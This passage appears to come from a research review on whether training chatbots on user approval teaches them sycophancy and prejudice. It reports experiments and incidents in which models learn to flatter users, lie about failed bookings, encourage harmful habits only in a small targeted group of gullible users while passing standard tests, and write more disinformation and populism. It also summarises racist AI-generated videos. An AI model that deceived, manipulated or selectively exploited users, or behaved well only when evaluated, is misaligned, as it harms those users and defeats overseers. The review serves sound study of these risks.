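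The users who asked political questions were liberals, conservatives, socialists or members of the alt-right, a far-right movement. The chatbot had to infer a user's ideology from the question. One user, for example, worried about screens in classrooms and asked whether schools should return to handwriting and mental arithmetic. The model that rated the answers, however, was given the user's ideology and told that the user would prefer answers that fitted it.

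The chatbot agreed with users fairly often even before training. Afterwards it agreed more strongly, however extreme their views were. The researchers had designed the simulated users to prefer agreement, so this is not evidence that real conservatives or socialists rate answers this way. More surprisingly, the model's earlier safety training did little to prevent harmful behaviour. The procedure could reinforce only answers that the chatbot produced, and at first it produced few harmful ones, yet it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds across the four settings.

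This setting comes closest of the four to involving prejudice, because some alt-right users probably expressed it. GPT-4o-mini scored how harmful the answers were and how far they adopted the user's politics, but it did not count generalizations about social groups. Williams and colleagues mention that only one of the four types of user drew particularly problematic answers. That type was probably the alt-right, in which case some of the answers may have endorsed a prejudice, but it's impossible to tell from the scores how many did.

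### Singling out 2% of users

In the therapy setting, the researchers also tested what happens when only some users reward harmful answers. Most of the simulated users gave higher ratings when the chatbot told them not to drink, gamble or steal, while a minority gave higher ratings when it encouraged them to. The chatbot saw notes on each user, much like a commercial chatbot's memory. The notes described the minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and everyone else as independent. Even when the minority made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the others sound advice.

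The cue did not have to be relevant. In a follow-up with equal numbers of exploitable and other users, the notes differed only in whether the person liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned to encourage the people who liked red. In another version, the notes and opening messages did not differ, so the chatbot had to work out during the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It gave harmful answers to 75% of the exploitable users and 20% of the others.

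A user's politics or religion can be as visible to a chatbot as a favourite colour. A chatbot might therefore learn to endorse a prejudice only to members of the groups that reward it, although the experiment did not test this. It would also be stereotyping those users, since group members who don't share the prejudice would get the same answers. An evaluator who posed as a typical user might not notice this. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity changed little after training, and they did not differ from the original model's when only 2% of users were exploitable.

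Adding examples of safe behaviour to every round of training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to discard harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead. On political questions, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. A filter for openly prejudiced answers might also leave subtler ones for a chatbot to learn from.

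Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, but all the models they trained are old by current standards. They argue from the 2% result that a few real users who reward harmful answers could be enough to produce this behaviour, so the simulated users don't need to be typical. They also cite a study of real people by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who evaluated their answers. That study covered factual and programming questions, not politics.

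### When the model cannot tell users apart

A chatbot can exploit a minority of users only if it can recognize them. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what a chatbot learns when the users who want agreement are hard to identify. They trained a small Qwen model in an existing environment where simulated users discuss their personal troubles and the model is rewarded for how the users feel at the end. In the standard mix, 24.6% of these users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from 0 to 50% and tested the trained chatbots on 1,000 conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole. The forum had blamed the poster in half of these conflicts.

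For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, the chatbot cleared 3 to 4 percentage points more of the blamed authors. With no validation-seekers, it cleared about 34% of them, the same as before training. Asking the chatbot to say directly if they were wrong gave blamed authors almost no protection. The rate at which it cleared them rose by 11 points on average, compared with 13 points for those who made no request.

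A chatbot could clear more blamed authors either because it has become worse at recognizing fault or because it has become more lenient with everyone. The researchers separated these explanations with a measure from signal-detection theory:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of blameless authors whom the chatbot clears, *F* is the share of blamed authors whom it clears, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Before training, the shares were 61% and 34%, so *d*′ was 0.28 − (−0.41), or 0.69. If the chatbot clears 50% of blamed authors after training, it must clear about 75% of blameless ones to keep the same *d*′. If it clears fewer, it has become worse at telling the two groups apart.

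At the end of training, *d*′ was no lower than at the start. The chatbot could still distinguish people who were at fault from those who were not, but it needed less evidence to clear someone.

When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the result resembled that of Williams and colleagues. The chatbot cleared at least 96% of the people who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the blamed authors who had other goals. The targeting therefore also appears when a newer model, a 2026 Qwen model, simulates the audience. However, the chatbot did not learn to target users in the one run that gave each type of user a meaningless label, so the result with favourite colours may not hold generally.

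If a chatbot can't tell which users hold a prejudice, a minority who reward prejudiced answers might make it more willing to endorse the prejudice to everyone, including people who ask for an honest opinion. But users who dislike the prejudice would give those answers lower rewards, so prejudiced answers could well receive less reward on average than other answers.

Published chatbots trained for empathy show a similar pattern to the experimental ones. When authors who had been blamed asked for honesty, five of the six usable models cleared them more often than the models they were built from did. These comparisons are weaker evidence, because the models also differed in their training data and methods. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that two particular models would show the effect, but only one clearly did.

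### Competing for customers, voters and likes

The simulated users in these experiments had explicit instructions to reward certain kinds of answer. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) gave their simulated audience no such instructions and examined which messages it chose. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches for electronics, speeches for US congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. In the prompts, they told the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

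GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, each with a short biography. The published examples of these biographies describe film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each product, candidate or article, the model being trained wrote two messages. Each audience member commented on both and chose the one they would buy from, vote for or like.

In the simpler training method, called rejection fine-tuning, the researchers kept the message that most of the audience chose, together with the reasoning the model had written before it, and discarded the other. They then trained the model to make the winners more likely by minimizing

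−log *p*(winner | item)

averaged over 1,024 items. Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to the winning text. The second method, text feedback, adds a term for each audience member's comment:

−log *p*(comment | item, both messages)

The model thus learns to predict what the audience will think as well as to imitate the winners. Neither formula includes a check on whether a message is true.

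A simple calculation shows how the choice between two messages can change a model's style. Suppose a share *p* of its speeches use populist language, and a populist speech beats a non-populist one with probability *w*. The populist share among the winners is then

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w*

If *w* is 50%, the share stays at *p*. The researchers measured a populist share of 26.7% for Qwen before training and 30.0% after. If the model copied the winners exactly, a *w* of 58.5% would produce that rise, so a slight preference in the audience would be enough to explain it.

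GPT-4o judged the messages that each model wrote for another 1,024 items. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem, with the relative change from the untrained model in brackets.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57.1%) | 1.27 (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 (+5.7%) | 2.60 (+14.0%) |
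| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12.5%) | 29.87 (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6.2%) | 24.97 (+8.5%) |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22.3%) | 7.23 (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26.2%) | 6.41 (+26.2%) |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139.2%) | 4.79 (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 (−14.7%) | 5.53 (−28.9%) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 (+5.6%) | 1.86 (+16.3%) |
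| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 (+26.5%) | 1.37 (+39.8%) |

Populism rose by an average of 9.8% (about 2.5 percentage points) and election disinformation by 25.4% (about 1.4 points). An earlier version of the paper gave 6.5% and 16.9% because its averages included the untrained models' zeros. The trained models also became slightly more successful, with the audience choosing them over their untrained versions between 50.1% and 57.5% of the time.

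### How much the increases prove

The most quoted figure, a 188.6% rise in social media disinformation, comes from one model, Qwen, trained with one method. Its count rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's disinformation fell under the same method, and the two models ended up at similar rates. El and Zou's abstract also combines results from different runs. The 4.9% gain in vote share came from Llama with text feedback, while the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism reported beside it came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning.

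GPT-4o counted a message as disinformation if it added a number or statistic missing from the source, whether or not the figure was true. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. A false claim about a group that didn't include a number would not have counted.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, whose members were described only by randomly assigned age, sex, education, income and urban or rural home. Populism rose again for both models and both methods, by 19.3% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. Only populism and misrepresentation rose in all eight combinations of model, method and audience. The populism result is more reliable, because the misrepresentation rates are based on so few pitches that chance could explain several of the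 increases.

The researchers also tested one of the trained models on real people. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions, one written by the original Llama and one by Llama trained with text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy the product. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had preferred the same model 55.9% of the time, so in this case it predicted people's overall preference well.

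This doesn't mean that people preferred the misleading pitches. Llama's rate of misrepresentation had risen by only about 0.3 percentage points, far too little to account for a six-point advantage. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps clearer or livelier writing. The researchers did not run a similar test for elections or social media, so we don't know whether real voters would have rewarded the populist speeches.

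### Simulated reactions and real engagement

In all these experiments, language models both simulate the audience and judge the texts. The judgments are easier to check, because people can label the same texts. For *Moloch's Bargain*, people labelled 100 messages and agreed with GPT-4o on 88. Checking the simulated audience would require finding out what real people choose when nobody is paying them to compare two texts.

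Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Too Good to Be Real?*, using 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Quora, Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu. They ranked answers by votes only against others to the same question, so that popular questions weren't compared with obscure ones, and divided them into four levels of engagement. They then asked versions of DeepSeek, Claude, GPT and Llama to write answers aimed at each level.

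The researchers scored each answer for logic, emotional appeal and expressiveness. In answers meant to get more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Among real answers, those with explicit logic tended to get slightly less engagement, while those with emotion and memorable expression tended to get more.

The researchers next trained simple predictors to estimate an answer's engagement level from its scores. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual levels, and how often each predictor picked the most engaging of four answers, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

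| Trained on | Tested on | Correlation | Top answer picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers | AI answers | 0.95 | 90% |
| Real answers | AI answers | 0.76 | 80% |
| AI answers | Real answers | −0.07 | 25% |

The models' judgments of what engages people were consistent but did not predict votes on real answers. Language models that judged real answers directly did little better, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.18. A predictor trained on the scores of real answers reached 0.36, so the text contains some information about engagement that the models missed.

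Training on a simulated audience might therefore teach a model to write thorough explanations when real users would reward emotional writing. If posts that match people's prejudices gain attention through anger or fear, a simulated audience could underestimate how much real users engage with them. The study did not measure prejudice, so this is only a possibility. Votes also depend on who wrote an answer and when, so the correlations don't show that emotional writing caused the engagement.

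The same study suggests why the sales pitches did well with people. When annotators compared an AI answer written for engagement with a matched real one, they preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of pairs, even though they thought the real answer was more likely to be human in 93.3%. The sales test also had people compare texts side by side. Simulated audiences may predict these choices better than they predict what people vote for while browsing. If so, the success of the sales test doesn't carry over to likes on social media.

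Recorded opinions might make a simulated user more realistic than a short biography would, but the personas in *Moloch's Bargain* had no such record. The 20 personas had varied backgrounds, but they were not independent judges, because one model produced all their reactions and its own biases could affect every vote. Adding more personas played by the same model would not remove this shared bias.

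### Which posts models expect to be engaging

Language models also help choose which posts people see. Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, tested models on this task without training them. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash lists of 100 posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the top ten. They used six prompts, including one for the posts that would get the most likes, shares and comments, one for the most informative posts, and a neutral one with only the instruction to rank them. The experiment produced 5,400 top-ten lists.

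The models received the text of the posts but no votes or information about the authors. Their choices therefore reflect what they associate with engagement. The audit did not compare those choices with the posts' actual engagement.

An automatic classifier scored each post for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the average available post scored about 0.13. When asked for engaging posts, Claude chose posts that scored 0.138 above that average, Gemini 0.120 and GPT-4o mini 0.028. Claude's selections were therefore roughly twice as toxic as the average available post. When asked for informative posts, all three models chose posts with below-average toxicity.

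A simulated audience could reward or punish toxicity depending on how researchers describe its task. *Moloch's Bargain* instructed its personas to choose the post they would like. Asking them to predict which post would get the most shares might have produced different winners. Researchers would need to test several wordings before attributing a result to competition.

The models also chose more polarized posts on average, by 0.157 on a scale from 0 to 1 when asked for engaging posts and by 0.208 under the neutral prompt, so the request for engagement can't fully explain the preference. The measure may partly reflect a post's subject rather than its divisiveness. The average polarization score was 0.45 on Twitter/X, 0.80 on Bluesky and 0.82 on Reddit, which nearly matches the shares of posts about news and social concerns (45%, 78% and 82%). The models strongly favoured news over posts about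 daily life, so some of their apparent preference for polarized posts may be a preference for news.

On Twitter/X, the models also favoured posts by authors the researchers had classified as left-leaning. Left-leaning authors' share was about 9 percentage points higher among the selected posts than among the available ones, while right-leaning authors' share was about 4 points lower. If a simulated audience had the same tendency, training a model on its choices could shift the model's messages to the left and away from the views of the people the audience was meant to represent.

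### Populism, polarization and toxicity as proxies for prejudice

None of these measures is a good proxy for content that matches people's prejudices. The populism test in *Moloch's Bargain* checked whether a speech used charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". It would count a speech that blames immigrants for a broken system the same way as one that promises to fight for the people against corrupt officials, even if the second speech doesn't generalize about any social group.

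One of the trained models wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". This comes closer to prejudice because it attributes hostile aims to a political group. If that counts as a negative generalization about a social group, some of the added populism may have been prejudiced. Measuring how much would require labeling which groups the speeches mention and what they claim about them.

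A post that insults a group can be both toxic and prejudiced, but a furious post about an airline can be toxic without being prejudiced. A limiting generalization about a group would probably get a low toxicity score if it were phrased in friendly words.

A high polarization score is even weaker evidence that a post endorses a prejudice, because a news report about a racist attack and a post defending the attack could both score highly. A model that selected more of both would increase polarization on this measure, though only the defence might endorse a prejudice.

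Congruence also depends on the audience's beliefs, which none of these scores reflect. Dorothy's biography mentions her aunt and uncle, her dog and her wish to see the Wizard, but not her opinion of any social group, so even a perfect stereotype detector could not have shown whether the winning speeches matched the prejudices of voters like her.

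## Deployed systems and creators that learn from user reactions

Real people's reactions have also shaped what AI systems produce. OpenAI trained a version of ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, Meta trained a model to write advertisements that people click on, and some creators who make videos with AI repeat whatever draws views. These cases don't depend on a simulated audience behaving like a real one, but nobody designed them to study prejudice.

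### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The company had wanted a more intuitive default personality, but the new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

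OpenAI trains each update on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like a response, and the weight given to each affects what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

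Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. To see how that can happen, take an invented example in which correcting a user's mistake earns on average 0.4 points more reward than agreeing with it, and each of three changes reduces this difference by 0.15 points. With any one change, correcting still earns 0.25 points more, so mild optimization makes agreement rarer. With all three, agreeing earns 0.05 points more, so agreement becomes more common.

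OpenAI published neither the real weights nor a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Its claim about the role of the thumbs data is therefore an informed judgement, not an experimental result. The claim fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that chatbots become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT's users do. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. People can rate an answer before they find out whether its advice was good.

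### Why the tests before release missed it

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's required pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

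The A/B test was a poor check for this fault. It measured thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, choices between answers shown side by side, and how people used the model. If users tend to give thumbs-ups to answers that agree with them, a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will also do well in a test that counts them. The expert testers judged the model by a different standard, which is probably why they noticed a problem that was not visible in the test results.

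On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. These measures address what went wrong, but its plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction may help less, because satisfaction is still a form of approval. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received advice that agreed with them were more likely to say they would return for more.

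OpenAI also planned to let users choose from several default personalities and to offer more personalization. People who want blunt criticism could ask for it, but those who enjoy flattery could presumably choose a personality that flatters them. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

In this case OpenAI optimized a mixture of rewards in which users' approval had more influence than before. In its two post-mortems, OpenAI did not mention prejudice or count harmful replies of any kind. Some of the anger that the model fuelled may have been directed at social groups, but OpenAI published nothing that shows how often this happened. Its safety evaluations at the time focused mostly on malicious users, so they might not have caught a chatbot agreeing with someone who sincerely believed a stereotype.

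### Meta's ad-writing model

People may click on an ad whether or not they approve of it. Facebook advertisers can enter ad text and have Meta's Text Generation tool suggest variations. They choose up to five versions, and Meta's software favours the ones that perform best. In November 2023, Meta released the first model behind the tool, which imitated a curated set of ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained to write ads with a higher click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click.

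The reward came from past tests in which advertisers tried several human-written texts for the same ad, keeping the image, title and target audience the same. The researchers kept English texts with at least 2,000 views each and formed about 7 million pairs, marking the text with the higher click-through rate as the preferred one. They then trained a reward model on these pairs, using the same formula that developers use for human preferences. On pairs not used in training, the model picked the text with the higher rate about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

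The researchers next trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to maximize

reward − *b* × (distance from the starting model) − *a* × (length of the text)

where *a* and *b* set the strength of the penalties. Without the length penalty, the model tended to write ads that were too long. Even with both penalties, more training eventually produced irrelevant or repetitive texts that still earned high scores. The researchers therefore chose a version from before this point, using a second reward model and a small set of human judgements to find it.

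From February to April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or an improved version of the imitation model. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% interval implied by the standard error is about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but could be very small. Advertisers with AdLlama created more variations (an average of 19.9, compared with 16.8) but not more ads.

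Those extra variations make the 6.7% gain harder to interpret, because it reflects both how well AdLlama wrote and how many versions advertisers used. Meta's software can choose better when it has more texts to choose from, and advertisers could ignore or edit AdLlama's suggestions.

The reward may also depend on who saw each text. El Fraihi and colleagues found that Meta's software shows differently worded ads to different people. The pairs came from a tool that searches for the best text while the ad runs, so a text could have won partly because the software showed it to people who click more.

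### Whether anyone has checked its texts for stereotypes

Meta optimized its model for clicks, and advertisers chose which of its texts to use. Jiang and colleagues report no test for stereotypes, and no outside audit of the model's texts seems to have been published. The audits by Islam and by Pauli and colleagues covered general-purpose models that had not learned from clicks.

AdLlama could have learned stereotypes without anyone at Meta intending it. For example, if ads for washing powder got more clicks when they addressed mothers, AdLlama would learn to address mothers more often. Generalizations like this, which limit people to a role, seem a more likely risk than open hostility, because nearly half of the advertisers in the experiment were in retail, professional services or entertainment, and few shops would choose an ad that insults a group. But if a stereotype put readers off,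 training on clicks would make it rarer.

AdLlama learned from one round of data on human-written ads. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training so the model could discover new approaches. With repeated rounds, any stereotype that attracted clicks would also have more chances to spread.

### Creators who repeat what draws views

Some creators of AI-generated videos do the selecting themselves, by making more of whatever drew views. The video generator stays the same throughout, and it matters mainly because it makes each video cheap to produce.

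Soon after Google released its video generator Veo 3 in May 2025, TikTok users were posting eight-second clips, apparently made with it, that portrayed Black people as monkeys or criminals. In the most popular clip covered by Media Matters' *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views*, which had 14.2 million views, a police officer spots a Black person and starts shooting. Other clips mocked Asian and Jewish people or showed Latin American immigrants saying they did not want to work.

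Another set of TikTok videos showed migrants in small boats being threatened or killed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) describes one with nearly 4 million views, in which a white man tells South Asian people in a boat that they may land only if they promise to wear deodorant. TikTok permanently banned several accounts and removed 23 videos after the journalists contacted it. It said it removes 99% of rule-breaking content before any user reports it. Google said its tools would get better at reflecting its policies.

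A similar video on Facebook, which showed an invented immigration raid and was made with OpenAI's generator Sora, reached 4 million views, according to 404 Media's *AI-Generated Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook*. OECD's *AI-Generated TikTok Videos Spread Sexist and Racist Stereotypes* (2026) describes animated clips in which fruit and vegetables act out these stereotypes.

Some creators work in networks. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025) identified 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups run from Sri Lanka, with a combined audience of 1.6 million, most of which posted anti-migrant content aimed at Britain. One page had represented a Mexican church before it switched to AI-generated posts against migrants. The network's most popular AI-generated image, of soldiers at the cliffs of Dover, received 123,000 likes. The network's operator taught other people how to earn money this way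 and told them that political subjects were most likely to spread quickly.

DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) reports that the operator, Geeth Sooriyapura, said he targeted old people because they don't like immigrants. He used a stereotype about his audience to choose which stereotype to show them, as did the invented campaign that assumed Paul was xenophobic.

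The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) describes a devout Muslim in Pakistan who ran Britain Today, a Facebook page with 192,000 followers that posted anti-Muslim videos and memes. He told the reporters that his English was poor and that he had not understood the posts: "I just knew that I was getting views." The reporters doubted that he could have missed all the visual clues. But if his account is even partly true, he found this content by following views, without needing a theory about his audience, and would not have chosen it for its message.

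He deleted many of the posts after the interview, and Meta removed the page and a linked Instagram account when the journalists reported them. Similar posts continued on other pages. The Sri Lankan newspaper Daily Mirror (2026) describes a BBC investigation from the same month into dozens of connected accounts that used AI-generated videos to portray Britain as declining because of immigration and Islam.

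### What creators earn

The Pakistani creator said that Britain Today alone earned him about $1,500 a month. Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* reports that Sooriyapura claims to have made $300,000 from his pages. He sells courses on making money, so he has a reason to exaggerate.

Both men's methods relied on a Meta programme that pays creators according to views, plays and engagement. Under Meta's rules, inflammatory content about immigration may earn less or nothing, but ISD found that the company enforced the rules poorly.

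Income on TikTok was less direct. According to an older Media Matters report, one of TikTok's payment programmes covered only videos longer than a minute, which would have excluded eight-second clips. Creators could still use such clips to attract followers and sell products to them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found 11 accounts that posted racist AI videos and had products listed in TikTok's shop, where the commission is usually up to 20%. TikTok confirmed that three of the accounts had made sales.

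YouTube shares advertising revenue with creators. Global Disinformation Index's *Monetising Hate* (2026) examined 100 English-language channels that it says publish hate speech. It estimated that ads on these channels would bring in $13.3 million in 2026, of which YouTube would keep about $6 million. The estimate covers videos whether or not AI made them.

*YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube has closed 16 channels, with 4.7 billion views in total, to curb low-quality AI videos, and is testing surveys that ask viewers to flag them. Viewers' judgements could offset the incentive to maximise watch time, but viewers asked about quality might not flag a prejudiced video that is well made.

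These earnings show that prejudiced videos can be profitable, but not that they earn more than other videos. A video that costs almost nothing to make needs only a modest audience to be worth posting.

### What view counts leave out

The investigations looked for prejudiced videos, and the popular ones are the easiest to find, so the findings don't show whether prejudice makes a video more likely to succeed. In a hypothetical example, creators post 10,000 AI videos, 1,000 of them prejudiced, and 20 of the prejudiced ones pass a million views. A reporter could write an accurate and alarming article about those 20 without knowing how the other 9,000 videos did. If 180 of the others also pass a million, both kinds succeed 2% of the time and prejudice makes no difference. If only 45 do, prejudiced videos are four times as likely to succeed, and if 450 do, they are less than half as likely.

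AI videos on other subjects also draw large audiences. Thousands of invented scenes of mass protest, for example in Iran and Venezuela, received more than 89 million views, according to Maldita.es' *TikTok polarization industry* (2026). PolitiFact counted 24.9 million views for fake videos of weeping soldiers and similar scenes from at least 11 accounts.

IBTimes UK's *TikTok's AI Videos Reach Billions* reports that about 350 AI-driven TikTok accounts published 43,000 posts in total, which received 4.5 billion views, or about 105,000 per post. Four of the clips that Media Matters lists had fewer views than that average, which shows that a large view count means little without knowing what is usual. The comparison is not evidence that prejudice reduces an audience, because neither collection is a random sample and a few very popular posts can raise an average.

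Other influences can raise view and follower counts too. The Sri Lankan network's most viewed post, with 8.3 million views, showed images of a real rally that as many as 150,000 people had just attended. Fifty-six of the network's pages also bought advertisements, which may have brought in some of its followers.

A view also doesn't show what the viewer believes. A comment endorsing the message of one racist clip received more than 2,000 likes, so part of its audience evidently agreed. But critical comments also count as engagement, and two British councillors criticized the Sri Lankan posts. The investigations document prejudiced content, but none measured viewers' beliefs, so they don't establish how far the content matched prejudices the audience already held.

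### Studies that compare prejudiced posts with others

The best comparison uses comments written by people. Ferrara (2026), in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, analysed 1.76 million comments from 2025, mostly on Facebook pages in Singapore, that mentioned one of eleven social groups. A language model labelled 3,323 of them as hateful, and its labels matched a person's in 95% of a sample. Ferrara then compared the engagement that hateful and neutral mentions received on Facebook, including within the same thread to control for the thread's popularity.

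Overall, hateful comments got less engagement than neutral ones. Hateful comments about immigrants got more, but those about religious groups or LGBTQ people did not. The creators in Sri Lanka and Pakistan had also settled on anti-immigrant hostility as the subject of their videos. However, a comment below a news story is very different from a video in a feed, and the data contained no information about the people who reacted.

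For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues drew representative samples from all public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Annotators labelled 540,000 tweets, of which about 0.29% were hateful. Violent hate speech received slightly more engagement in its first ten minutes than comparable tweets, but the difference was not significant. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and those with the most engagement were, if anything, the least likely to have disappeared. A sample collected months later could therefore make hate look more popular than it was.

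A third comparison points the other way. In *ArabDiscrim* (2026), a collection of Arabic Facebook posts, those about discrimination drew 284 interactions on average, 75% more than the overall average of 162. This result is harder to interpret because a post about discrimination may condemn it, and people who respond with sympathy or anger may be taking the victims' side.

*Examining AI-generated historical narratives and their reception* (Brolich and Neovesky, 2026) compared comments on AI-made TikTok videos that show historical events through the eyes of someone living at the time. Comments on videos about the Holocaust had a higher rate of hate speech than comments on videos about the Black Death. This shows that the subject affects how people respond, but the study did not test whether prejudiced videos reach more people.

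No published study seems to have made that comparison for AI-generated videos. The Sri Lankan network would be a good place to try it, because some of its pages occasionally posted in favour of immigration as well as against it. Comparing the two kinds of post on the same page in the same month would keep the followers, the operator and the payment rules roughly constant.

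## How to measure whether training favours prejudice

To find out whether training on people's reactions makes a chatbot more willing to endorse a prejudice, researchers would have to test a model before and after training, with users who hold the prejudice and users who don't. They could build most of this study from existing methods. Comparing posts on a platform wouldn't be enough, because it can show which content spreads but not how training changes a chatbot.

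### The matched-user test

In a matched-user test, researchers ask a model the same question on behalf of users who differ only in their beliefs. Sharma and colleagues ran an early version in 2023, asking chatbots to comment on arguments, poems and maths solutions. In some prompts, the user claimed to like or dislike the text. The chatbots were more positive when users said they liked it, and the researchers used the difference to measure sycophancy.

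For prejudice, the measure would be

gap = *E*(holders) − *E*(others)

where *E* is the share of replies that endorse a stereotype, first for users who hold it and then for otherwise identical users who don't. Suppose users ask how a bakery should train two immigrants it has just hired. Half of the prompts add "I think immigrants are lazy" and the other half "I don't think immigrants are lazy". A reply that recommends watching the new bakers closely in case they slack off would count as an endorsement, even if it never mentions where they come from. The table gives an invented result.

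| | Endorsement for holders | Endorsement for others | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12% | 8% | 4 |
| After training on approval | 27% | 9% | 18 |

The gap has grown by 14 points, almost entirely because the model now endorses the stereotype more often when talking to people who already believe it. If each percentage came from 1,000 independent replies, the 95% margin of error on the growth would be about 4 points. With 100 replies each, it would be 13 points, nearly as large as the growth.

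The gap is informative only alongside the two rates. A model that endorsed the stereotype in 30% of its replies to everyone would have a gap of zero, even though it would be spreading the prejudice to people who had never held it.

Two more versions of the prompt would help explain a gap in endorsement between users who hold a stereotype and users who reject it. One states no belief, which would show whether the model endorses the stereotype more for users who hold it or less for users who reject it. The other attributes the belief to someone else, as in "My brother thinks immigrants are lazy". If this raised endorsement as much as the user's own belief did, the model might be responding to the mention of the stereotype rather than to what the user believes. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which models agreed more with beliefs stated in the first person than in the third.

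The users being compared must also differ only in the belief. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a study in which models were especially sycophantic towards users presented as Hispanic. If the users who held the belief were mostly of one ethnicity or age, the gap between them and the other users would partly reflect how the model treats that group.

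Real users seldom state a stereotype outright, so some prompts should convey it through earlier messages or a memory profile. Jain and colleagues have already done this for politics in general, and a study of prejudice could copy their method of having users rate how closely each answer matches their own views.

### A second model trained for accuracy

Any further training can change a model, so growth in the gap doesn't by itself show that rewarding approval caused it. Researchers would train a second copy of the model on the same prompts but reward it for correct answers. If that copy ended at 13% for holders and 8% for others, its gap would have grown by 1 point. The other 13 of the 14 points by which the first copy's gap grew would then be due to rewarding approval instead of accuracy.

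For a fair comparison, both copies should end up about equally far from the original model. Using the same setting for optimization pressure wouldn't ensure this, because one reward may vary over a wider range and change its model more.

The study would also need several copies of each model, trained from different random starting points, to separate the effect of approval from chance differences between training runs. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that five leading reward models differed in the direction of their gender bias, even though their training data partly overlapped. They concluded that such preferences depend largely on the individual training run.

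Researchers could train a third set of copies on approval combined with rewards for accuracy and safety, as developers do. The results would be closer to what happens in a commercial chatbot, while training on approval alone would isolate the effect of approval.

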